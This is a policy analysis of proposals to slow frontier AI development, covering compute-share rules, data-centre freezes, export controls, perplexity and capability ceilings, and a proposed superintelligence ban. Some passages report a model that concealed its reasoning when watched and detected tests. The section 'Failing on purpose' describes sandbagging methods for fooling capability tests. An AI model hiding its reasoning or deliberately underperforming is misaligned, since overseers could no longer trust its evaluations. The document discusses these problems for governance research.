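Casper and colleagues face the same difficulty, because they would let developers leave work that only reduces risk out of their compute counts. They would require a detailed, auditable justification that the work does not also raise capabilities. This seems workable for their examples, which include filtering child sexual abuse material from training data and testing for national security risks. But a quarter of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 would have cost more than $2 billion, and research on that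 scale would probably include much work that is hard to classify.

The AI Futures Project would have the regulator check that companies publish the work, not whether it counts as safety research. A company that used this share of its compute for capability research would pay for all of that research and then give the results to its competitors. By default, companies would have to publish the code and results of everything they ran on this compute. With advance approval, they could withhold some code, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture, and researchers could ask auditors for further redactions case by case.

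The group would start the safety minimum at about 5%, so that little harm would follow if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government could raise the minimum to 25% after adjusting the publication rules until they produced safety progress without much capability progress. If the customer minimum stayed at 70% in the meantime, companies would have 25% left for capability research, five times as much as under the full proposal, so the early version would mostly test the publication rules.

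Publication makes the regulator's job much easier but leaves some need for judgment. Auditors who consider redactions must make sure that companies still publish any capability progress, so they have to be able to recognise it. But there would be fewer such decisions, and the auditors could see the full records.

Compulsory publication also has drawbacks. A company may keep its best algorithms and production systems out of experiments whose code it must publish, and safety researchers would then study systems unlike the ones that matter most. This is why the group allows exceptions. Published capability findings would also reach foreign developers, so the group limits compulsory publication to safety research when the United States acts alone. AI 2040: Plan A, the group's proposal for an international agreement, would make all AI research public.

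Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises that broader version. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could then apply all the banned techniques almost instantly. The objection is weaker against the domestic rule, which covers only part of the research and is meant to discourage capability work there, but it applies to any capability findings companies still publish.

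The AI Futures Project considers one alternative about as good. Companies could keep their safety research private while auditors checked that it was safety research and estimated how much each company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The government would adjust the minimum based on those estimates. Researchers could then work on the real systems, but the regulator would again have to make the judgment that publication was meant to avoid.

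### A share is not a fixed quantity

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses half of them for capability research. The rule limits that research to 5% of its chips, or 5,000, a tenfold cut. But if the company doubles its chips every year, that 5% grows to 10,000 chips after one year and 40,000 after three. It reaches the original 50,000 after about 3.3 years (the base-2 logarithm of 10).

It would get there sooner if some of the safety research also improved capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that this would be equivalent to giving another 5% of compute to capability research, so the rule would have the same effect as a 90% customer minimum. The cut in the example would then be fivefold.

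| Yearly growth in total compute | Years to regain the old amount, no leak | Years with the extra 5% leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 2 times | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 times | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Fourfold growth is plausible. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs in April to June 2026 were four times as high as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Spending is only a rough guide to the number of chips, though, and such growth may not last.

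Even after the company regains the old amount, the rule keeps capability research below the level it would otherwise have reached. Without the rule, the company in the example would by then be using 500,000 chips for this research, ten times as many. But a percentage limit does not stop research from growing. To hold the quantity constant, the government would have to cut the 5% share to 2.5% if the company's chip count doubled in a year, or to 1.25% if it quadrupled.

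A tenfold cut in compute also slows progress by less than tenfold, because each step up in capability requires multiplying compute, as ChinaTalk points out in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The newsletter cites an IFP estimate that leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. If the same relationship held within one company, a tenfold cut would set it back by about 11 months. This comparison is crude and could be badly wrong once AI does most of the research.

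### Where the delay falls

The AI Futures Project modelled that later period. It assumed that the government imposes the 70% and 25% minimums when companies reach Automated Coder, that companies spend the remaining 5% on capability research, and that safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% would. For the path without regulation, it used the median assumptions of two of its forecasters. The group plotted the resulting paths but gave no single figure for the delay. The result depends on how much safety research helps capabilities, and the project's figure for that is a guess. If none of the safety research helped, companies would effectively have 5% for capability research, and if half of it did, they would have 17.5%.

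The group's main criticism of its own proposal is that most of the extra time comes at relatively low levels of capability. A proportional slowdown adds the most time to the stages that would have taken longest. If the rule makes each stage take three times as long, it adds two years to a stage that would have taken a year, but only two months to a later stage that would have taken a month. The group would rather have the time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AIs could help with safety research. It sees one advantage in an early delay, which is that competitors would have less to steal or copy while companies are bad at protecting their models.

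The government could postpone some of the slowdown by starting with low minimums and raising them as capabilities grew. IFP would go further and let companies divide their compute freely until automated research crossed a threshold of severe risk. The government would then encourage them to move compute and staff towards customers, new applications and safety work, under a plan drawn up in advance to keep them commercially viable. This would delay the slowdown until the danger was closer, and avoid years of unnecessary restrictions if it never came. But IFP leaves the threshold to be set in guidelines by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, and it does not exist yet. For now, the 70% minimum is much closer to being enforceable.

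## Limits on data centres and chips

Under a percentage rule, the compute left for capability research grows whenever a company adds chips. A government could limit total compute by restricting where companies build data centres, how those centres get electricity, or where chipmakers may sell. American officials already do all three, but seldom to slow AI down.

### The Texas pause

About a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States would go to Texas, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the main Texas grid, and the grid's operator, ERCOT, could not approve any more until it was complete. Companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90% of the new requests came from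 data centres.

In his letter to the regulators, Abbott (2026) gave grid stability as his purpose and did not mention artificial intelligence. He wanted to know about each project's tax breaks, power, water, owners and effect on the neighbours.

The order covered cloud and cryptocurrency sites as well as AI. It probably exempted about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid and sites that generate all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Data centres that already had a connection could keep running. The law firm Gibson Dunn concluded that the order was not a moratorium on development. ERCOT postponed sorting projects of 75 megawatts or more, which it had planned to finish in August, but did not ask to move the April 2027 deadline for its connection study results, according to the firm's *What Governor Abbott’s Data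 Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026).

Energy analysts at BNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). But much of what is in the queue may never be built. The chair of the state's utility commission had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*).

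In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres too. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two campaign groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after his order. Abbott's press secretary said the agency had approved no permits. HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that the agency said it had suspended the permits in question, and that it shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper.

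Abbott lost his re-election on November 3, and the agency resumed normal reviews on November 16, before ERCOT had published any findings. One of the first permits went to a $24 billion project by SpaceX, which also develops frontier models. By December 3, 95% of the projects in the audit had answered ERCOT's questions, but only six had indicated that they might make their answers public, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present it a week later.

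The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on January 19 and has promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passes new protections. She doubts that she can stop projects the state has already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. A bill with majority support in the state senate would set rules on cooling, water reporting, grid connections and tax breaks from September 2027, but it would not limit the size of the models companies train.

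### A national moratorium

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on March 25. Unlike Abbott's letter, the bill cites the dangers of AI as a reason, and its findings quote the 2023 pause letter. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres nationwide, including work already under way.

Under the Senate text, a site is an AI data centre if a company uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also qualifies if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can take at least 20 kilowatts each. Connected sites under common control count as one. The power test is easy to apply, and large AI sites are far above the threshold. Six buildings on one campus in Abilene, Texas, total about 618 megawatts.

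The moratorium would have no end date and would last until Congress passed laws that make the federal government approve AI products before release, protect workers from displacement by AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, that they create union jobs without subsidies, and that nearby communities can refuse them. One of the laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly. Several of these conditions are matters of political opinion, so in practice the moratorium would last until a majority in Congress wanted to end it.

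The Department of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine for building anyway. The department would also publish quarterly reports on each site's finances, water, energy, noise, wages and other local effects. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or what the company uses them for, so they would reveal little about the pace of AI except through energy use.

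Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, and it went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). When the two lawmakers presented the plan in March, most members of both parties rejected a moratorium. Its prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers. Two weeks later, a group of sitting and newly elected House Democrats called for its passage, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The senior Democrat on one of the two committees also supports a national moratorium, according to the campaign group Food & Water Watch. But the bill expires with the current Congress in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, could also veto it.

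Some states and counties have acted on their own. New York imposed a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications, DCD reported.

### Export controls

The United States already limits China's access to compute. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. It has tightened and loosened the rules several times since. An American company can still buy as many chips as it can afford, so the controls are meant to slow China rather than the whole field.

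Supporters of pacing favour export controls because a country with a longer lead can slow down more without falling behind. The Institute for Progress recommends stronger controls on chipmaking equipment from the United States and its allies, fewer gaps in chip controls, and better government records of where American chips are sold. It expects a longer American lead to leave more time for managing the risks of automated AI research.

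Amodei makes a similar argument. In November he asked Congress to include three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, in the annual defence bill, as thezvi notes. As introduced, MATCH would press allies to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, AI Overwatch would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to countries such as China, and Chip Security would require exported chips to include a way to confirm their location. Location checks could also help enforce a limit on the whole field, because inspectors would need to know where the chips are.

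The Sanders bill would use export controls very differently, banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium. Hardly any country has such laws, so American chipmakers could sell to almost no new AI data centre anywhere, and companies could not escape the moratorium by building abroad with American chips. They could still use chips from other countries, and China would have even more reason to make its own.

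### Why a construction freeze works slowly

Installed chips keep working during a freeze, so its first effects depend on how much construction is under way and whether that construction may continue. Texas has about 3,400 megawatts of data centre capacity in operation, another 4,700 under construction and nearly 29,000 planned, according to estimates from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield cited in Life:Powered's *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*. These figures include data centres that have nothing to do with AI.

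| Rule | Eventual capacity in Texas | Compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze, and companies build everything planned | About 37,000 MW | 11 times |
| No new projects, but construction continues | 8,100 MW | 2.4 times |
| All construction stops | 3,400 MW | No change |

Even a permanent ban on new projects would therefore let capacity in Texas more than double. At the Abilene campus, for example, the last two buildings came online around November 1, three months into the grid pause, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Kern cites, though the cloud company Oracle has not confirmed it.

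A company that can't build new data centres could still put newer chips into its existing ones and get more computation from the same electricity. The Sanders bill tries to prevent this by banning upgrades, but it doesn't define an upgrade. If replacing a broken server with a newer model counts as one, routine maintenance could become illegal, and if it doesn't, companies could steadily replace their old chips with newer ones.

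Once total compute stops growing, a frontier company can still move chips from serving customers to training, research and internal use. At Anthropic, customers get only about a third of the compute, so moving all of it would increase that other work by about half at most. A company could also extend its largest training run, since doubling the run's length on the same chips doubles the compute it uses. Algorithms would also keep improving.

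A construction freeze might therefore have little effect on the best models for a year or more, and then slow their progress without stopping it. This is a serious weakness if the danger is as close as Amodei fears, because the agents he warns about would run on chips that companies have already installed or will install soon. A freeze would also be hard to adjust, because if the government lifted it after the risks turned out to be small, the missing data centres would still take a long time to build.

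### Who would lose the compute

Governments can impose these limits quickly, which is their main attraction. A large data centre is hard to hide, and it needs power lines, permits or a power station of its own. Officials can refuse these without knowing anything about machine learning. Abbott stopped new grid approvals in Texas with a two-page letter, whereas a rule on how companies divide their compute needs auditors who understand what the chips are doing.

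Officials who control only the buildings can't choose which uses of AI to slow. In the Los Angeles Times article *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026), an industry group warns that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, and says that banking, telehealth and air travel depend on data centres. The group has an obvious interest in saying so, and existing services would not stop. But if chips become scarce, their owners will probably sell to whoever pays most, and frontier companies can outbid most hospitals and schools, so a freeze could affect ordinary users before it slows frontier training.

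The exemptions in Texas also favoured companies with money. Lawyers advised developers in a hurry to consider ways to start without going through ERCOT's connection process, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The usual way is to install gas turbines on the site. Kern found that the projects going ahead, such as a plant Chevron is building for Microsoft, tend to have their own power and a customer. So a grid pause may remove many speculative projects while leaving the ones that frontier developers want most.

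Local limits are also an unreliable way to regulate the pace of AI development because most of their supporters want something else. A voter who opposes a data centre because it might raise her electricity bill has no reason to oppose it once that risk is gone. Life:Powered, an advocacy group, argues that data centres can lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. It cites Alabama Power's plan to cut rates by $160 million in 2027, mainly because of expected revenue from data centres. If more utilities did the same, support for moratoriums might fall even though the risks of AI had not changed.

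The Institute for Progress warns that a political backlash driven by fear of AI could lead to "broad bans on new data centers", which would slow AI research but also keep new computing power from being used on other problems. It wants Congress to make sure that companies can build data centres in the United States and get enough electricity for them. A general construction ban does not meet either of the conditions set out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the institute. The paper says that any measure should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.

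The institute's own plan for reallocating compute is much better targeted, but the government can't carry it out yet because it lacks both the risk thresholds and, as Fist and colleagues concede, a mature technology for checking how chips are used. A construction freeze works too slowly to be a good stopgap. A government that needed to slow frontier training within months would do better to order companies to use their existing chips to serve customers, as the AI Futures Project suggests.

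## A ceiling on measured capability

Unlike a construction freeze, which acts on chips and so slows every use of AI, a capability ceiling limits what models can do. Developers may not pass a measured level of ability until they meet a stated condition. The idea comes from company safety policies. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes companies' promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay release or development if those protections are not ready in time. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that customers could not easily get that help.

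Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published voluntary frameworks of this kind by 2024. In November 2026, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits for the whole industry. They disagree about what to measure and who should set the limit.

### OpenAI's proposal

On November 22, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a concrete milestone. They would then set another limit and repeat the process. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

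Pachocki thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining, and that later training only brings them out. He also expects AI to speed up pretraining research. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before a new model suddenly began producing groundbreaking results. He thinks AI could conceivably make a similar run of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

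Some evidence already suggests that monitoring is getting harder. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) that OpenAI's Astra model wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading.

### What perplexity measures

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To measure perplexity, testers run the model on text that it did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities and take the exponential. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

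perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 2.15, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

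OpenAI's figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. These are log-perplexities (also called cross-entropy loss), the average before the last step, which was 0.77 in the example. They can't be perplexities, because even a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Pachocki doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but developers normally use natural logarithms, so the conversions below assume the figures are in nats per token.

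| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Model used on open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The step from the mathematics model to the range in the last row is no bigger than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A limit just above that range could therefore start to matter soon. Pachocki predicted only that important new abilities would appear in that range, and did not propose it as the limit.

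### Weaknesses of the measure

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. The first is that companies are hard to compare because they train and test their models on different data. OpenAI's figures measure how well its models predict the company's own internal code, which competitors normally can't see. The results also depend heavily on the type of text used. Pachocki warns that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. If a ceiling were based on code, a company could stay under it by training on less code, even as its model became very capable in biology.

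Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a passage, with a negative logarithm of 90. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 120, the first model scores 0.90 per token and the second scores 0.75, although they predict the passage equally well. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* found that correcting for these differences changed models' perplexities by between zero and more than 20%. A 20% change in perplexity is about 0.2 on OpenAI's logarithmic scale, roughly the improvement from GPT-3.5 to models scoring just below 0.8.

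Regulators could fix this part of the problem by dividing the total by the number of bytes in the passage, which doesn't depend on how a company splits the text. They would still have to choose the text. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring language models on 546 separate domains, because the usual single score combines very different kinds of language. A regulator could do the same with private text that no developer had trained on, but someone would have to decide how much each domain should count.

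Perplexity also misses abilities that a model gains after pretraining. Reasoning makes a model far more capable but doesn't improve its perplexity. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A ceiling slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, including its reasoning models. This is the most serious of the four weaknesses for a rule on pace, because a company that reached the limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning.

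Pachocki also admits that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. He sees it as a warning that new abilities are coming, but it doesn't show which ones. He says it was not at all clear in advance that particular abilities would appear at particular scores. Thezvi doubts that the lower score necessarily caused the improvement in mathematics, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

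The last weakness is that nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model can reach. This floor is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Not knowing it makes it hard to space the limits sensibly. If the floor were 0.50, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23% of the avoidable error. If it were 0.65, the same fall would remove 55%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger jumps in intelligence as models approach the floor. Developers who set limits at equal intervals might therefore allow ever larger jumps in ability.

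### Replies, and what Pachocki left open

OpenAI's rivals and outside researchers mostly welcomed the figures. Microsoft went furthest, with its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reporting that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft splits text the same way as OpenAI and OpenAI let it use the test data. Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested that other companies might need different test data and a score per byte.

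Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, called perplexity a natural metric for limits in many pacing schemes. A colleague, writing in a personal capacity, was unsure perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Better algorithms gradually weaken a compute cap, as the calculations for the 10^24 FLOP limit showed. A perplexity limit would apply to improvements in pretraining whether they came from more chips or better methods.

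Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of the measurement. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI has little held-out data. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspects that Anthropic has similar scores for its own models and has urged the company to publish them. Thezvi thinks securities law could make publishing them difficult before December 14, when the quiet period after Anthropic's share sale ends.

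Altman said he hoped the field could agree on common limits, and linked the idea to the White House accord that AI companies had signed in September. Critics who call pacing proposals vague are right about Pachocki's. OpenAI can report its models' scores to two decimal places, but Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, as PYMNTS noted. He also didn't name anyone to check the scores. His milestone is only an example, and two companies could easily disagree about whether a new monitoring method counts as a successor to the old one.

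### Thresholds set by an agency

Amodei proposed his version on November 30, as the fifth of his principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, instead of capping compute, he would rather let regulators block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds. A model could pass a threshold if its developer had made matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei did not suggest any values.

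The legislative framework Anthropic published in June uses a compute threshold, together with revenue and spending, to decide which developers the rules cover. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants to move eventually to capability thresholds, because the compute needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall. A fixed compute cap would become less effective for the same reason.

The two proposals would detect different dangers. In his principles, Amodei also calls for tests of biological and cyber risks, loss of control and threats to national security. These tests measure the finished model, so they cover what it learned after pretraining, and their results are much easier to connect to a particular harm. But they can miss a danger nobody thought to test for, which is one reason Pachocki wants a general measure. He warns that OpenAI's current tests may not cover the abilities he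 expects next.

Pachocki wants developers to commit to an industry standard, whereas Amodei wants an agency with legal powers, because a company that ignored a voluntary limit could put everyone at risk. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Those limits would need a different measure, because no perplexity score corresponds to human intelligence.

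Amodei and Pachocki both leave values unspecified, but Amodei's omission is the smaller problem. Legislators often leave technical limits to an agency, and a statute that named the agency, the dangers to consider and a deadline would at least make someone responsible for choosing those limits. The nearest thing Anthropic has to a draft is in the third version of its safety policy, which matches capability thresholds to the protections it thinks the whole industry needs. Thezvi complains that the company prefers capability tests but has not named a concrete metric to use in place of perplexity.

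An agency would also have to keep its thresholds current. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that rules based on a model's characteristics can quickly go out of date and may be hard to update. They would instead regulate the large companies that build frontier systems. They also point out that a system's abilities depend partly on the software around the model and the compute used to run it. A model that passed its tests in January could therefore exceed the ceiling in June without further training if someone gave it better tools.

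The agency could still use compute to choose which models to test. Otherwise it would have to test every model or rely on companies to report their own models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended this use of compute in 2024.

### An index as the legal measure

The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It takes the same approach as the common scale that Ho and colleagues used to estimate efficiency gains. Each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the expected score is:

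score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the model should score 50%. If its ability is half a unit above the difficulty and the steepness is 2, it should score about 73%. Statisticians choose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, which lets them compare models that took different tests.

As the basis for a ceiling, an index has one important advantage over perplexity, which is that it measures finished models and so includes their gains from reinforcement learning and reasoning. But it needs a steady supply of hard tests, because scores barely change once models are well above a benchmark's difficulty. With a steepness of 2, a model two units above that difficulty should score 98.2%, and a model three units above it 99.8%, even though the extra unit represents almost two years of progress at the recent rate on Ho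 and colleagues' scale. Pachocki makes a similar point in favour of perplexity, saying that the benchmarks people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were mostly useless by the time of GPT-4.

If a law used the index, updating the index could also change a model's legal status, because new benchmarks and results can change the estimated ability of older models. A model could then cross the limit without being modified. The law could prevent this by fixing one edition of the index for each year, but that edition would become less reliable as models reached the top of its tests. An overall score can also hide a dangerous skill, since a model might do badly on history and law and still be very good at designing viruses. An index therefore seems better suited to pacing general progress than to limiting a particular danger, which needs its own test.

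### Learning the result too late

MIRI chose to limit compute partly because a test at the end of training may come too late. A capability ceiling could still stop a company from using or releasing the finished model, but someone could steal it. A rule would have to specify what the company does with a model that exceeds the ceiling, for example whether it must delete the model or may keep it in secure storage.

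Amodei would require risk assessments when a company starts to train a frontier model, when it starts to use one internally, and before release. An agency could then intervene early, but would have to rely on a forecast. It could also test versions saved during training and stop the run before the model reaches the threshold. The threshold would need a safety margin, because reinforcement learning and better tools can add abilities later.

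A perplexity cap would be practical to follow because developers track this kind of prediction error throughout pretraining and can stop as the score approaches the limit. They can also forecast it fairly well. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss on its internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A company that had agreed to a perplexity limit could therefore hardly claim to have exceeded it unexpectedly. Forecasts may be less reliable when the training method changes, however, and they don't show which abilities a model will have at a given score.

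### Failing on purpose

Developers normally want high benchmark scores because they attract customers, but a ceiling would give them a reason to want low ones. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on tests "sandbagging". A company could do it crudely, by submitting an early version of the model, or by testing it without its usual tools and with limited time for reasoning. It could also train the model to fail questions that look like the official test, but to do the same work properly for staff.

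Deliberate underperformance could badly distort an index. With a steepness of 2, a model that should score 73% but deliberately scores 50% appears half a unit less capable. If it did this on every benchmark in the index, it would hide nearly a year of progress. Companies that sell a model would struggle to advertise its abilities while reporting poor results to the government, but companies that keep their best models internal would not have this problem.

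A company could manipulate perplexity too, by adding a step that spreads the model's probabilities more evenly across the possible tokens. This would worsen the model's score, and the company could remove the step after the test. An inspector could find the step fairly easily with access to the model itself, but not from the results alone.

A model might also underperform without its developer wanting it to. According to 80,000 Hours, testers found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. A model that recognises a test could fail it on purpose, though this finding doesn't show that Astra did. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests as they enter the range he is worried about, so capability tests may become less reliable just as a ceiling starts to matter. A model probably has less opportunity to underperform on purpose when testers measure perplexity, because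 they score its predictions of ordinary text instead of asking it to complete a task.

Testers can look for hidden abilities by briefly training the model on the tasks it fails. A model that already has the skill should improve much faster than one that has to learn it. Testers can also compare the official results with what the model does for the company's own researchers. Written reports are a poor substitute for this access. Thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game, and says that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually uses.

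## A legal ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit anyone in the United States from developing or deploying a superintelligent system, however strong the evidence that it was safe. A capability ceiling, by contrast, lets developers exceed it once they have met its safety condition. The bill would also pause work on less capable but still advanced systems until a new federal department had written rules for them.

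The sponsors announced the bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. It had no number that day, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. As with the data-centre moratorium, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

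### What the bill would forbid

The published text counts a system as superintelligence if it either outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the technology blogger Ganglani (2026) notes that a model with narrow skills, such as the ability to design a pathogen, could arguably meet the second test.

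The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, the same as the European threshold. It would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

Staffing is easier to check than safety, but tying the pause to staffing would let the president decide how long it lasts. A president who wanted AI to advance quickly, as President Trump does, could fill the department with people who would write weak rules within months, while one who wanted to slow AI down could leave posts empty and keep the pause going for years.

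The bill also covers what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists a model's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. It is less clear what would happen to a model with one of these abilities. Casar describes a ban on such systems, while Stan reports that the official summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. The sponsors also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. If a company only had to remove an ability, it could keep the rest of its model, but under a ban its staff might already have committed a crime.

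People who violate or try to circumvent the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution. By comparison, the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is 35 million euros or 7% of global turnover.

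A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce all this, with advice from a board of experts. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

### Where superintelligence begins

Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their first summary, included systems that match humans. The press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* covered only systems that exceed them. Sanders used a much higher standard on X, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets another.

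| Definition | Compared with humans | Range of abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary, September 3 | Matches or exceeds them | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| Bill as introduced, September 23 | Exceeds them | Most domains or tasks |
| Sanders on X | Smarter than any human, and able to act beyond human control | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | Smarter than humans | All cognitive tasks |

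These differences could decide whether a product is legal. Suppose the department tests a model in ten domains and finds that it beats the average adult in eight, the average professional in five and the best specialist in two. The model exceeds humans in "most domains" only if it is compared with the average adult. The result also depends on how officials divide up the domains, since mathematics would count for more if it were split into ten domains than if it were treated as one.

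The first summary also covered any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach human level. That provision would include models that gain abilities from better tools after their official tests, but it would also hold developers responsible for changes other people might make.

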